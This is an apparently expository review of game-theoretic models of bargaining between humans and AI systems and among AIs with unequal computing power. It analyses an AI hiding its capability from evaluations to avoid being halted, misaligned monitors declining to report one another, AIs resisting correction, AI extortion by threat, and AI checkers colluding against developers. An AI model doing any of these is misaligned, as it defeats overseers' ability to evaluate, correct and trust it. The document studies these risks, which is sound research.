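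A developer also could not test a system for an alignment of 0.98, because the number depends on the units in which the modeller measures the AI's goal and human welfare, and there is no natural exchange rate between them. Only the claim that the requirement approaches 1 holds for any fixed choice of units, and it assumes insatiable goals. The exchange condition depends on neither the choice of units nor insatiable goals, so it is the firmer of the two results.

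### Stopping before the balance shifts

Humans who foresee a worse deal might halt AI development before it happens. Mohseni models this as a version of the commitment problem, in which a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. After the first period, humans can halt and keep the current agreement, or continue and bargain again with a stronger AI. They halt whenever the later agreement would give them less. If some later division would have been better for both sides, halting loses that gain, and a binding promise from the AI would prevent the loss.

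In his numerical example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100, and he tries a grid of values for its later independence and bargaining power. Humans halt wastefully in 65% of these cases when α = 0, 86% when α = 0.8, 43% when α = 0.99, and none when α is 0.998 or higher. A moderately aligned AI can lead to more wasteful halts than an indifferent one because it gives humans all the resources in the first period, so they have more to lose by continuing. One example cannot establish that this would happen generally, but it shows that it can.

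Humans also have to know when to halt. Suppose they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, and that a capable AI can hide its ability at some loss to itself. Let V be what the AI gains if humans continue, and η the chance that an evaluation catches the deception. Hiding benefits the AI if the loss is less than (1 − η)V. If V is 10 and evaluations catch 30% of attempts, hiding benefits the AI when the loss is below 7. An aligned AI has the same incentive, so a hidden capability is not evidence of bad intentions.

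This result requires highly capable AIs to be rare enough for humans to trust a low score. It also assumes that an aligned AI cares only about outcomes, so it would not hold if developers succeeded in training the AI to value honesty for its own sake. Mohseni instead recommends never letting the decision to halt depend on capability alone.

### Whether alignment would last

So far the AI has been a single party with fixed goals, but developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, and the variants that spread may not be the ones that treat humans best. Mohseni assumes that each variant grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned variant leaves humans a share x_a. A misaligned one leaves them nothing, but monitors catch it with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if the expected penalty, σq, is smaller than x_a.

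Suppose aligned variants leave humans 0.2 of their resources, monitors catch half of the misaligned variants, and those caught lose 80% of their resources. The expected penalty for misalignment is 0.4, which is more than the 0.2 that aligned variants give up, so misaligned variants die out. Now suppose the monitors come from the same AI population, and misaligned monitors report nobody. If a fraction z of the population is misaligned, the penalty falls to 0.4(1 − z), which equals 0.2 when z is one half. Misaligned variants still die out if they start below that tipping point, but they take over if they start above it. If monitors caught only 30% of misaligned variants when all monitors were aligned, the tipping point would be about 17%.

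The more resources aligned variants leave to humans, the easier their population is to invade. If they left humans half, an expected penalty of 0.4 would no longer prevent invasion, even with perfectly loyal monitors. In a related result without penalties, several AIs care about humans to different degrees. If even one that holds resources cares too little, it keeps its share, outgrows the others and brings humans down to their baseline or below in finite time.

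The growth assumption fits AIs that own resources and reinvest them, but it fits less well where companies choose which models to run. Mohseni covers such cases by counting any loss as a penalty, including when a developer retires a model or customers leave it. A developer that reliably retired misaligned models would impose a very large penalty, so the risk comes mainly from misalignment that developers cannot detect or have no commercial reason to remove.

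### Which humans have leverage

An AI's dependence on humans gives no particular human leverage if the AI can buy the same help elsewhere. Suppose two identical groups can each run the factories that an AI needs. Each had a payoff of 0.63 before AI and would have 0.3 if bargaining failed. If one group asks for 0.6, the other can ask for 0.55 and take the contract. They undercut each other until the price reaches 0.3, even if the AI could produce nothing without at least one of them. Similar competition left the weaker AI and the engineers with nothing in the core of the data-centre game. The two groups could avoid undercutting each other by forming a coalition that controls the supply.

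If several AIs compete for human help and humans can work with only one, the AIs bid the human share up to 1 − θ. This gives humans half the resources when θ is 0.5, but only a tenth when it is 0.9. Competition among AIs lets humans keep more of the value of their help, but does not increase that value.

If governments hope to control AI through chips and data centres, it therefore matters who would hold the controls. In another of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls what the AI needs. The elite stays above its baseline without any alignment until θ reaches 0.92, while everyone else needs the AI to have an alignment of 0.81 when θ is only 0.5. The gap arises because he assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and a higher cost of conflict. With the elite's values for those two parameters, everyone else would also need no alignment at θ = 0.5.

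### Comparative advantage

Salib and Goldstein illustrate comparative advantage with a lawyer who hires an accountant to do her taxes, even though she could do them faster herself. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Smith (2024) applied the idea to a future in which AI is better than people at every job. In his example, a given amount of computing power lets an AI produce $1,000 of value in an hour-long medical appointment or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in the appointment, but she gives up far less than the AI would by holding it, so she has the comparative advantage in medicine.

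The argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, which for Smith is computing power. Like Salib and Goldstein, he did not extend the argument to cases where energy is the bottleneck. Horses kept their comparative advantage at pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but their owners found better uses for the land and labour that horses required. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he thinks well-paid human work is possible but not guaranteed, and he favoured some limit on data centres so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy people need.

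*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that fail under strong AI. Mohseni's more specific reply is that comparative advantage shows that humans add something (θ < 1), but mutualism requires them to add more than they use (1 − θ > x_h). Suppose the land, food and energy that support the doctor for an hour could instead run more AI, producing $300 of output. She would still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but an AI that maximized only output would gain by taking her resources and losing the $200 she produces.

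Smith and Mohseni disagree less than they seem to. The model has a single kind of resource, so the AI could use anything humans use, which is the exception Smith allows for. His hopeful case depends on computing power having bottlenecks that humans do not share. He points to the cost of a chip factory, which has doubled about every four years according to a rule of thumb called Rock's Law. While such bottlenecks last, extra land and energy would add little to what an AI can do, so it would lose little by leaving them to people.

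### Would an independent AI bother to harm humans?

The losses in Mohseni's model also depend on δ, the harm that humans suffer when bargaining fails. Barnett (2024) gave a reason to think δ might be small. In the discussion below *Consider granting AIs freedom*, his post supporting legal rights for AIs, he argued that as humans become less central to the economy, AIs can harm them more easily but have less reason to do so. Few people have reason to act against hunter-gatherers today, because hunter-gatherers rarely obstruct anyone's plans, but they would face more opposition if they ran the world's major governments.

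Wild animals are a harder case, because people destroy their habitats without any ill will. Barnett expected humans to fare better because they can negotiate and make agreements, and may enhance their own abilities. AIs might also protect weaker agents because they could themselves become weaker than newer AIs. This last reason works only if other AIs enforce a norm of protecting weaker agents, so it again depends on whether the expected penalty is large enough.

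The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected in the same discussion that a peaceful bargain may amount to extortion. An AI could offer not to release a pandemic if humans doubled its wealth. Humans would prefer to pay, and the AI could later demand more. Barnett replied that such extortion would not leave humans worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much new value. He acknowledged that he had not fully defended this view.

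This claim is about the no-interaction baseline, and it does not follow in Mohseni's model. An AI that does not need, fear or care about humans would accept no agreement, and humans get (1 − δ)b_H. The AI's capability does not appear in that expression. Economic growth, however large, would give such an AI no reason to share.

Mohseni agrees that if δ is zero, humans keep what they had. Mutualism would still end, but nobody would be worse off. He doubts that δ would be zero, since an AI with insatiable goals would want the resources humans hold and could raise the price of those resources without violence. He also argues that people value the power to correct AI, and that an AI with even a modest goal has reason to resist correction. People who value that power need some alignment whether or not AI goals are insatiable, and the better their oversight works, the more alignment they need.

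Barnett's scenario shows a weakness in the model's usual settings. With γ at zero, the AI's disagreement payoff is what it would get if it held all the resources, which is hard to reconcile with humans keeping everything they had. If law or force let humans keep 30% of resources when talks failed, a fully independent AI would lose 30% of its output, equivalent to setting γ at 0.3. Humans could then bargain for up to 30% and would need only 20%. Secure property would therefore protect them even from an AI that neither needed nor cared about them. Mohseni replies that somebody must enforce property rights. If humans have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be another AI or a constraint inside the AI, and either one raises the question of alignment again.

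### When the strong simply trade among themselves

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, start from different assumptions and reach a different pessimistic conclusion. Their agents only decide whom to buy from. They cannot fight and do not compete for land or energy. Each agent spends fixed fractions of its money on the other agents' products and on its own production, and the total amount of money never changes. An agent's payoff is the money it holds in the long run multiplied by the benefit it gets from each unit it spends.

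Suppose agent A gets a benefit of 1 per dollar from its own production and b per dollar from buying from agent B, and likewise for B. If both spend everything on each other, each holds half the money in the long run. If A stops buying while B continues, A eventually holds all of it. A will therefore prefer to hoard if B's products are worth less than twice as much to it as its own. With b = 1.8, full trade would give each agent 0.9, while no trade gives each 0.5 if they start with equal amounts. But an agent that hoarded while the other kept buying would get 1, so in equilibrium neither buys. With b = 3, full trade is an equilibrium that gives each 1.5, although no trade is still an equilibrium.

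An agent may do better buying an inferior product if the supplier spends more of its money on what the agent sells. In one example, an agent can get a payoff of 9.8 per dollar from a supplier that spends 1% of its money on the agent's products, or 1 per dollar from a supplier that spends half its money on them. Buying only from the first leaves the agent with about 3% of all the money and a payoff of 0.271, while buying only from the second leaves it with 27% and a payoff of 0.274.

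Cai and colleagues then consider two strong agents, which are superintelligent AIs, and two weak ones, which are humans. They assume that every buyer gets more per dollar from either strong agent than from either weak one. A strong agent never buys from a weak one, because it could spend the same money on itself, get more for it and keep the money. Any money that a weak agent spent on a strong one would therefore never come back, and the weak agent would end up with nothing. So in every equilibrium, each agent buys only from itself or from the other agent in its group, and the humans get nothing from the AIs.

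Humans in this model keep exactly what they would have had without the AIs, because the strong cannot take resources from the weak. In Mohseni's model, humans can end up far below that level, or above it while the AI still needs them.

The complete separation comes largely from the assumption about benefits per dollar, which prevents weak sellers from attracting customers by cutting their prices, as Smith's doctor does. Each agent also offers only one kind of product, so comparative advantage cannot arise. And because the model counts only long-run benefits, it ignores what a weak agent could gain by spending its savings on superior AI products today. Cai and colleagues list different types of products, a preference for earlier benefits and a growing money supply as extensions for future work. Any of these might restore some trade between the groups.

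## Theory: agents with unequal computing power

In the models of Mohseni and Cai and colleagues, a strong AI produces more than a weak one but does not reason any better. Every agent finds its best strategy instantly and without using any computing power. To study an AI that can out-think its rival, theorists need to limit how much each agent can compute, and they have done so in three ways. Some cap the memory an agent's strategy may use. Others ration computation or reduce an agent's payoff as it computes more, so that the agent has to decide what is worth working out. A third group limits how many moves ahead an agent looks.

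### Counting to the last round

A finite automaton is a simple model of a computer with limited memory. It has a fixed number of states, each tied to one move, and a rule that sets the next state based on the other player's last move. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an automaton with one state can only cooperate forever or defect forever. Two states are enough for the "grim trigger", which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever.

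Suppose two AIs play 100 rounds. In each round, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With unlimited memory, both defect in every round and finish with 100 points each. Neither can be punished for defecting in round 100, so both defect then, which removes the reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first round.

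If both AIs are capped at 99 states and both use the grim trigger, each gets 300. An AI could get 301 by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, but this plan needs 100 states. The other side's moves are the same in every round, so the automaton can keep track of the round only by moving to a new state each time. With 99 states, the best alternative is to defect from round 99 on, which gives 299. Cooperation in every round is therefore an equilibrium.

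Abraham Neyman proved a much more general result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). For any whole number k, if the game has a large enough number of rounds T and both automata have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium gives both players an average payoff within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. An automaton with T² states can easily count to T, so such an equilibrium has to use up the automaton's memory, for instance by making each player reproduce a long random pattern of moves.

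A later theorem by Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, implies that only one of the players needs to be limited. Suppose A has at most 97 states and B has no limit. A uses the grim trigger, and B does the same except that it always defects in round 100. A gets 297 and B gets 301. A would do better to defect first, in round 99, but it cannot count that far, and defecting from round 97 would bring it only 295. A's limited memory raises both players' payoffs, with A's rising from 100 to 297.

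Cooperation breaks down once both automata are large enough to carry out every possible strategy. In this game, that takes at most 2^100 − 1 states (about 10^30), one for each sequence of moves the opponent could have made so far.

*Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) pairs an automaton with a perceptron, a simple neural network, and shows that each type of machine can carry out strategies that the other cannot, so comparing agents by size is not always meaningful. The two can still cooperate in almost every round in equilibrium.

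### How much larger a machine must be to exploit another

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Two players who choose at random break even on average, so a player can come out ahead only by predicting the other. Suppose a weak automaton has k states and a strong one has m.

If the strong player knows which automaton it faces, it needs no more states than its opponent. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) shows that the strong player can follow the weak automaton from state to state and choose the best reply to each. The weak player can defend itself by drawing a pattern of k moves at random and repeating it forever.

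Ben-Porath proved that with this defence the weak player's average loss shrinks to zero as k grows, even if the opponent's size is a fixed power of k, such as k³. At the start of each repetition, the strong automaton is in one of its m states, and each state determines a plan for the next k moves. Any one plan does noticeably better than chance against only a tiny fraction of the 2^k possible patterns, and this fraction shrinks exponentially as k grows. The strong automaton therefore needs exponentially many states to have a good chance of being in one whose plan works against the weak player's pattern.

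An automaton with enough states wins nearly every round. It can guess its opponent's pattern, play against it, and try another whenever a guess fails. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) puts the threshold for near-perfect prediction at about 2^k states, where k is the opponent's number of states. The change is gradual, since an automaton with 1.999^k states does almost as well.

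Having exponentially more states need not take much hardware, because a computer with k bits of rewritable memory has 2^k states. The strong player needs roughly one bit for each move in the weak player's pattern, so a pattern of a thousand moves takes only about a thousand bits. The weak player is safe only while its pattern is too long for the strong player to record, and it would be safer if it never repeated itself. Neyman notes that the zero-sum theory becomes trivial if automata can randomise at every move, because one state and a fair coin are then enough to break even against anyone.

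A strong player that can predict its rival also gains in negotiations, because the rival would do worse without a deal. Suppose two AIs can share 40 units if they agree, and otherwise play Matching Pennies for a stake of 10. If neither can predict the other, both have a disagreement payoff of 0, and with equal bargaining weights each gets 20. If one predicts every move, the disagreement payoffs are 10 for the predictor and −10 for its rival, so the predictor gets 30 of the 40 units and the rival gets 10.

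Two allies need a much smaller advantage to exploit a third player. In one of Neyman's examples, two players try to keep a third player's payoff low. The third can secure 5 on average if the two randomise separately, but only 4 if they coordinate their moves. When all the automata are large, the allies can coordinate in this way if each has, for example, the square of the third player's number of states. They can then agree in advance on a fixed pattern that looks random to the third player but not to them. Two agents acting together can therefore benefit from an advantage that would be worthless to one strong agent playing alone. The result applies to players who are already allied, and does not explain why they would join forces or how they would divide what they gain.

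### How a simple player can come out ahead

Gilboa and Samet, in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak*, matched a player limited to finite automata with an unlimited opponent. They considered only connected automata, which can return to any state, so the opponent's early moves can't do permanent damage. The unlimited player can therefore experiment until it understands the automaton and then play the best reply forever. Gilboa and Samet showed that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, and that the limited player can sometimes use this to "blackmail" it.

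The game of Chicken shows the effect in its simplest form. Suppose two AIs play it every day over a block of machines, with the same payoffs as before. A simple AI has one state, in which it always tries to seize the block. A clever AI soon works this out and yields every day, since it loses 1 by yielding and would lose 10 in a clash. Fighting for a week would not deter the simple AI, because an automaton with one state cannot change its behaviour in response to its rival.

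With a few more states, the simple AI can make more elaborate demands. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated forever, it can cooperate for two rounds, defect in the third, and then start again. If the clever AI ever defects, the simple one defects for five rounds before restarting the cycle. This strategy takes eight states. A clever AI that always cooperates gets 3, 3 and 0, an average of 2. Defecting at every opportunity earns it 4 once and then 1 for five rounds, an average of 1.5, and no other reply does better than 2. So the clever AI always cooperates, and the simple one averages 3.33, more than the 3 it would get if both always cooperated.

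The commitment belongs to whoever chose the automaton. If the simple AI's developers would replace it after a week of losses, the clever AI has a reason to fight for a week. The clever AI could also reverse the advantage if it could commit first. The simple AI's advantage also requires a game in which both sides have something to lose. In zero-sum games, Gilboa and Samet found that the unlimited player can hold any finite automaton to the payoff the automaton could guarantee itself.

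### When thinking has a price

A cap on memory can protect cooperation, but cooperation can break down if using more memory lowers a player's payoff. When two grim triggers meet in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, neither ever defects, so neither uses its second state, which punishes defection. If each state lowers a player's payoff even slightly, each player would do better to drop the second state and always cooperate. But then the other player can defect without being punished. The economist Ariel Rubinstein studied players who want both high payoffs and simple strategies, and Ben-Porath reports that this preference considerably restricts the set of equilibrium strategies.

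Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass extended the idea to computation in general in *Algorithmic Rationality* (2015). In their games, each player chooses a program, and its payoff depends on both the outcome and the computation the program uses. Some of these games have no equilibrium. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random gives a player a slightly lower payoff than playing a fixed move with the same result. A player who randomises could do better by always playing one of the moves it was mixing, so nobody randomises in equilibrium. But if both players make fixed choices, at least one of them can do better by switching. Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium assumes that randomising carries no such penalty.

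### What to work out before a negotiation

Two delivery companies each plan routes for their own trucks. They could drive fewer miles by pooling their deliveries, but planning the joint routes is a third, larger problem. All three problems are too hard to solve exactly, so each company runs an algorithm that keeps improving its plan until time runs out. *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) treats how each company uses its computing time as part of its strategy.

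In their model, computation is free, but each company has a fixed number of steps and can use each one on its own problem, the other company's problem or the joint one. At the deadline, one company proposes using its joint plan and offers the other a share of the value. If the other refuses, each company uses its own plan.

Suppose both agents know in advance who will make the offer. The responder should use every step on its own problem, because only a better plan of its own lets it hold out for more. If both also know exactly how fast the algorithms improve, the proposer should put all its steps into a single problem too. For example, suppose the responder's plan will be worth 30, and the proposer can produce either a joint plan worth 90 or a plan of its own worth 40. The proposer works on the joint plan, offers 30 and keeps 60. If the joint plan would be worth only 65, the proposer would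 keep 35 from a deal, which is less than 40, so it works on its own plan and there is no deal.

Larson and Sandholm's results for this predictable case also hold if one side has a better algorithm, provided both know how good each algorithm is, so we can use them to work out who gains from a faster computer. If it raises the value of the proposer's joint plan from 90 to 110, the proposer keeps the extra 20. If it instead raises the value of the responder's own plan from 30 to 45, the responder gets 45 and the proposer's share falls from 60 to 45. Nobody will use the responder's improved plan, so the extra computation only moves 15 units from the proposer to the responder.

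When progress is uncertain, the proposer may also want to study the responder's problem, even though this makes the joint plan worse. Suppose the joint plan is worth 100, the responder's own plan is equally likely to be worth 20 or 50, and the proposer's own crude plan is worth 10. An offer of 50 always succeeds and leaves the proposer 50. An offer of 20 succeeds half the time, which gives the proposer 45 on average. If the proposer instead spends one step finding out what the responder's plan is worth, the joint plan's value falls to 95, but the proposer can offer exactly enough. Its average payoff rises to 60, while the responder's falls from 50 to 35.

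If neither company knows which of them will make the offer, each wants a good joint plan in case it proposes and a good plan of its own in case it does not. Larson and Sandholm found cases where the only equilibrium is for both companies to choose at random what to work on.

Real negotiators can usually make offers before the deadline. Larson and Sandholm's later model, in *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents*, lets the two sides take turns making offers while they compute. In equilibrium, neither side makes an offer until the first deadline, so the outcome matches that of the simpler model. Waiting carries no penalty in this model and more computation can only improve the plans, so the agents have little reason to settle early. That could change if delay were penalized, and a faster agent might then gain by making the first good offer.

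### Coalitions that have to pay for their plans

Most coalition models assume that a group knows its best joint plan. The coalition of all agents is then often the most valuable, because its members could always act as they would have in smaller groups. *Coalitions among computationally bounded agents* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1997) drops this assumption. In its theory, agents can compute as much as they like but must pay for it, and a coalition stops improving its plan when further improvement would cost more than it is worth. A coalition's value is what its plan achieves minus the cost of finding it.

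Suppose there are three delivery centres. Any two can spend one hour computing a joint plan that saves 20 units. All three together can save 45 units, but their larger problem takes ten hours to solve. The price of an hour of computing determines which coalition is best and whether the best arrangement is stable, meaning that no group could do better by leaving it.

| Price per hour | Value of all three together | Value of any pair | Best arrangement | Stable? |
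|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 19 | All three together | Yes |
| 2.5 | 20 | 17.5 | All three together | No |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | One pair, one centre alone | No |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | Each centre alone | Yes |

At a price of 2.5, the three centres still do best together. But an equal split gives each of them 6.7 units, and any two could leave and share 17.5. No other split prevents this, because satisfying all three pairs would take 26.25 units. At a price of 25, no joint plan is worth finding. The example assumes that centres that form a coalition have to solve one big problem. If they could tell in advance that they should plan as a pair and a single centre, a larger coalition would never be worse.

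Sandholm and Lesser concluded that the price of computation and how quickly an algorithm improves its answer both significantly affect which coalitions are best and whether they last. They also ran experiments on real delivery data from five dispatch centres, which can form 31 coalitions. The routing problems were too large to solve optimally with the technology of the time.

The same framework can represent unequal computing power. Suppose one centre belongs to a strong AI that pays 1 per hour of computing, while the other two pay 4, and that any coalition can use its cheapest member's computer. The three together are worth 35, a pair that includes the AI is worth 19, and the other pair is worth 16. The full coalition is now both the best and stable. By the Shapley value, which averages what each member adds, the AI gets 12.7 units and the others get 11.2 each. The AI gets only slightly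 more than the others, despite computing at a quarter of the price, because they can find a decent plan without it. If they could not plan without it, the AI would get 18 and the others 8.5 each.

### Looking only a few moves ahead

An agent with plenty of memory may still be unable to foresee the consequences of its actions very far ahead. In *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games* (1995), the economist Philippe Jehiel modelled players who forecast only a limited number of moves. In a short negotiation, this limit can hurt or help, depending on who makes the first offer.

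Two agents, A and B, divide a sum that shrinks with each refusal. A makes an offer when 100 units are left, B makes one when 60 are left, and A makes a final offer when 20 are left. If both look ahead to the end, both know A could take all 20 in the last round. B would therefore have to offer A 20 in the second round, leaving itself 40. So A offers B 40 at the start and keeps 60.

Now suppose B looks only one round ahead. It treats the second round as the last and expects to take all 60, so it refuses anything less than 60 in the first round. If A offers less, B will discover its mistake in the second round and offer A 20. A would rather concede 60 now and keep 40, so B's shortsightedness raises its share from 40 to 60.

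The same limitation would hurt A. If A treated the second round as the last, it would expect B to take all 60 in that round, and would offer B 60 when 40 would be enough. B's gain also depends on A knowing that B is short-sighted. If A took B for a perfect planner, it would offer 40, B would refuse, and they would end up with 20 for A and 40 for B, wasting 40 units. B would then gain nothing from its short sight.

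### Equal and nearly equal agents

Developers with similar resources may build AIs that are almost equally powerful. *Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) studies pairs of agents whose computing power keeps growing while the relative gap between them shrinks toward zero. Each agent commits in advance to a sequence of moves that eventually repeats, and its computing power is the length of the repeating part. At first, Li and Deng require each agent to use all its power.

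In their version of Matching Pennies, the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. Suppose the player who wants to match repeats the two-move sequence heads-tails, and the other repeats the three-move sequence heads-tails-tails. Over six rounds, each move in the first sequence meets each move in the second exactly once, so each player appears to the other to be choosing at random with fixed odds. Each wins half the rounds. The first player could win two thirds by always playing tails, a gain of 1/6 per round. With longer sequences, the possible gain shrinks towards zero, and the agents approach an equilibrium.

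If both sequences have the same length, each move in one is always played against the same move in the other. A player that wins no more than half the rounds could then change its sequence to win all of them, a gain of at least 1/2 however long the sequences are. Li and Deng's main theorem is that agents with almost identical computing power can reach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game if and only if, from some point on, their power is never exactly equal.

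Li and Deng then let agents use less than their full computing power, and show that Matching Pennies then has no equilibrium, however much power the agents have. The agent with the longer sequence can shorten it to the length of the other's and win every round. If it would gain little by doing this, it must already be winning almost every round. But then the other agent could win almost every round by swapping heads and tails throughout its own sequence. So at least one of them can always gain 1/3 or more.

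Li and Deng interpret the failure to reach equilibrium, in which agents keep adjusting, as a form of trade. They equate equilibrium with the no-trade outcome of a classic economic theorem, which holds that rational traders with the same prior beliefs should not trade on private information, because an offer to trade reveals what the other side knows. They warn that trading in markets might stop if slightly unequal AIs always use their full computing power. But the agents in Matching Pennies exchange nothing that could benefit both, so the result is weak evidence about whether AIs would make deals.

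Equal power prevents equilibrium in this model only because each agent must settle on one predictable sequence instead of choosing one at random as Ben-Porath's weak player does. If the agents could randomize, two agents with sequences of equal length would each pick one at random and win half the time on average, and neither could gain by changing.

### When more computation helps, does nothing or hurts

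Extra computing power that is free and can be ignored cannot hurt an agent as long as the other agents behave as before. It can therefore hurt only by changing what others expect. When A can count to round 100, B no longer trusts it to cooperate. When the simple AI in Chicken becomes able to learn, fighting it becomes worthwhile for its rival. When B can see to the end of the negotiation, A offers it 40 instead of 60. In each case, the agent would like to have the extra power without its rival knowing.

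The benefit of more computation depends on what the agent uses it for. Finding a better joint plan can make everyone better off, whereas finding a better fallback or estimating the rival's fallback more accurately mostly changes how the gains are divided. In a purely competitive game such as matching pennies, even a large computing advantage doesn't help against an opponent that chooses every move by flipping a fair coin.

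An AI could try to benefit from weakness by limiting itself on purpose, but it would have to convince others that the limit was real. This may be hard when anyone can rent more computing power within minutes. If B suspects that A could add a few states halfway through the game, B can no longer rely on A losing count before the end.

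## Theory: agents that can commit, read or simulate one another

B would have no such doubt if it could read A's program and knew that A could not change it. People can rarely inspect each other's plans, but one AI might read another's code, run a copy of it, or bind itself to a rule that others can check. These abilities can make deals possible that would otherwise fail, but they also give agents new ways to make demands.

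### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. The programs read each other's code and then choose the moves. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such games in 2004 and defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player gains by submitting a different one.

Suppose two AIs play one round of the same prisoner's dilemma as before, in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. Each submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. Both cooperate and get 3. A player who submitted anything else would meet defection and get at most 1, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game never repeats. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, trace this program to work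 from 1984.

Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, and so are many pairs that favour one player. Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain any payoffs that the players' strategies could produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself, which here is 1. For example, once the programs recognise each other, A's might defect half the time while B's always cooperates, so that A averages 3.5 and B 1.5. B can't do better by switching, because any other program would earn it at most 1. An AI that could dictate which programs both sides submit could therefore take most of the gains.

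Exact matching is also fragile, since renaming a single variable ends cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that AIs built for different purposes may need very different code. A strong AI and a weak one are especially unlikely to have identical code, although both could hand the decision to the same short program.

*Proof-based* programs avoid this problem. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) and later work replaced the test for identical code with a search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such program, which cooperates if it finds a proof no longer than some limit k and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit this program.

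When two of these programs meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves the problem. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it has a short enough proof, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The proof system can establish this conditional from the programs' code, so it can also prove that both cooperate. If k is large enough, the programs find that proof and cooperate.

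The limit k is a form of computing power. If one AI's limit is too low, it finds no proof and defects. The other AI then finds no proof either, because its opponent defects, and both get 1. A strong AI might therefore gain by lending computing power to a weak one.

A third kind of program simulates its opponent. In *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018), the program cooperates with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs play each other, each simulation can start another, but each run has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so it stops after 100 runs on average. The last program to run cooperates, and all the others copy it. A player who always defected against this program would get an average payoff of only 1.03. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with the simulation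 taking the place of the previous round.

Adding a third player can make the simulations multiply forever, because if each program has to simulate two others, every run starts 1.98 new ones on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) compares these simulations to a hydra.

Real AIs may know much less about each other, perhaps only that they share a base model. Duclaux and colleagues gave programs partial information about their opponents in a prisoner's dilemma. More information allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in an evolutionary process where successful programs spread. The team considers this a risk because AIs that developers have set to check one another might cooperate against the developers.

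### When only one agent can simulate the other

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study a less equal situation, in which one player can pay to predict the other. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI is honest, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble could instruct the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice expects this and declines, so neither gains anything.

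Now suppose Bobble shares some of the AI's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it and see what it will do. If she always checked, Bobble would always be honest. But then checking would be a waste of money, so she would stop, and Bobble would cheat. In equilibrium, both sides randomise:

- Checking costs Alice $7,000 and saves her $100,000 if Bobble is cheating. She is indifferent between checking and trusting blindly when Bobble cheats 7% of the time.
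- Bobble earns $25,000 by being honest, or $150,000 by cheating when Alice does not check. It is indifferent when she trusts blindly one time in six and checks the other five.

Alice gains 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250 on average, and Bobble gains $25,000. But there is still an equilibrium in which Alice walks away, because she has no reason to pay for a check if she expects Bobble to cheat most of the time.

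If Alice had better tools and a check cost her only $1,000, Bobble would cheat 1% of the time and her average gain would rise to $23,750. Bobble would still get $25,000. Alice would still check five times in six, because that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. So once simulation is in use, the gain from making it cheaper goes to Alice. If a check cost more than $20,000, she would go back to walking away.

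Bobble benefits from being predictable because Alice's distrust was the only obstacle to a deal. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a broad class of trust games, some equilibrium with simulation leaves both players better off than any equilibrium without it, provided simulation takes few enough resources. A weak AI that wants a strong one to hire it therefore has good reason to make its code readable.

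Predictability harms the weaker AI when one player's gain is the other's loss, as in Matching Pennies. A player in such a game can normally protect itself by choosing at random, but Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulation reveals even random choices. To stay unpredictable, the weaker AI would have to flip a physical coin after the stronger AI had run the simulation.

Simulation can hurt both sides if their deal depends on privacy. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, two partners can start a business that earns them 100 each, and one of them protects the money with a password. If the other partner could simulate the choice of password, it would steal the money. The first partner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

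In Chicken, where two AIs contest a block of machines, being predictable can give the weaker player an advantage. Suppose a strong AI always simulates a weak one and then makes its best reply. If the weak AI decides to seize the block, the strong AI foresees this and yields, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. Kovařík and colleagues found that the ability to simulate can hurt the agent that has it, even if simulation is free and optional. But they assume that the simulator always makes its best reply. A strong AI that had bound itself to fight anyone who seized the block would not have this weakness.

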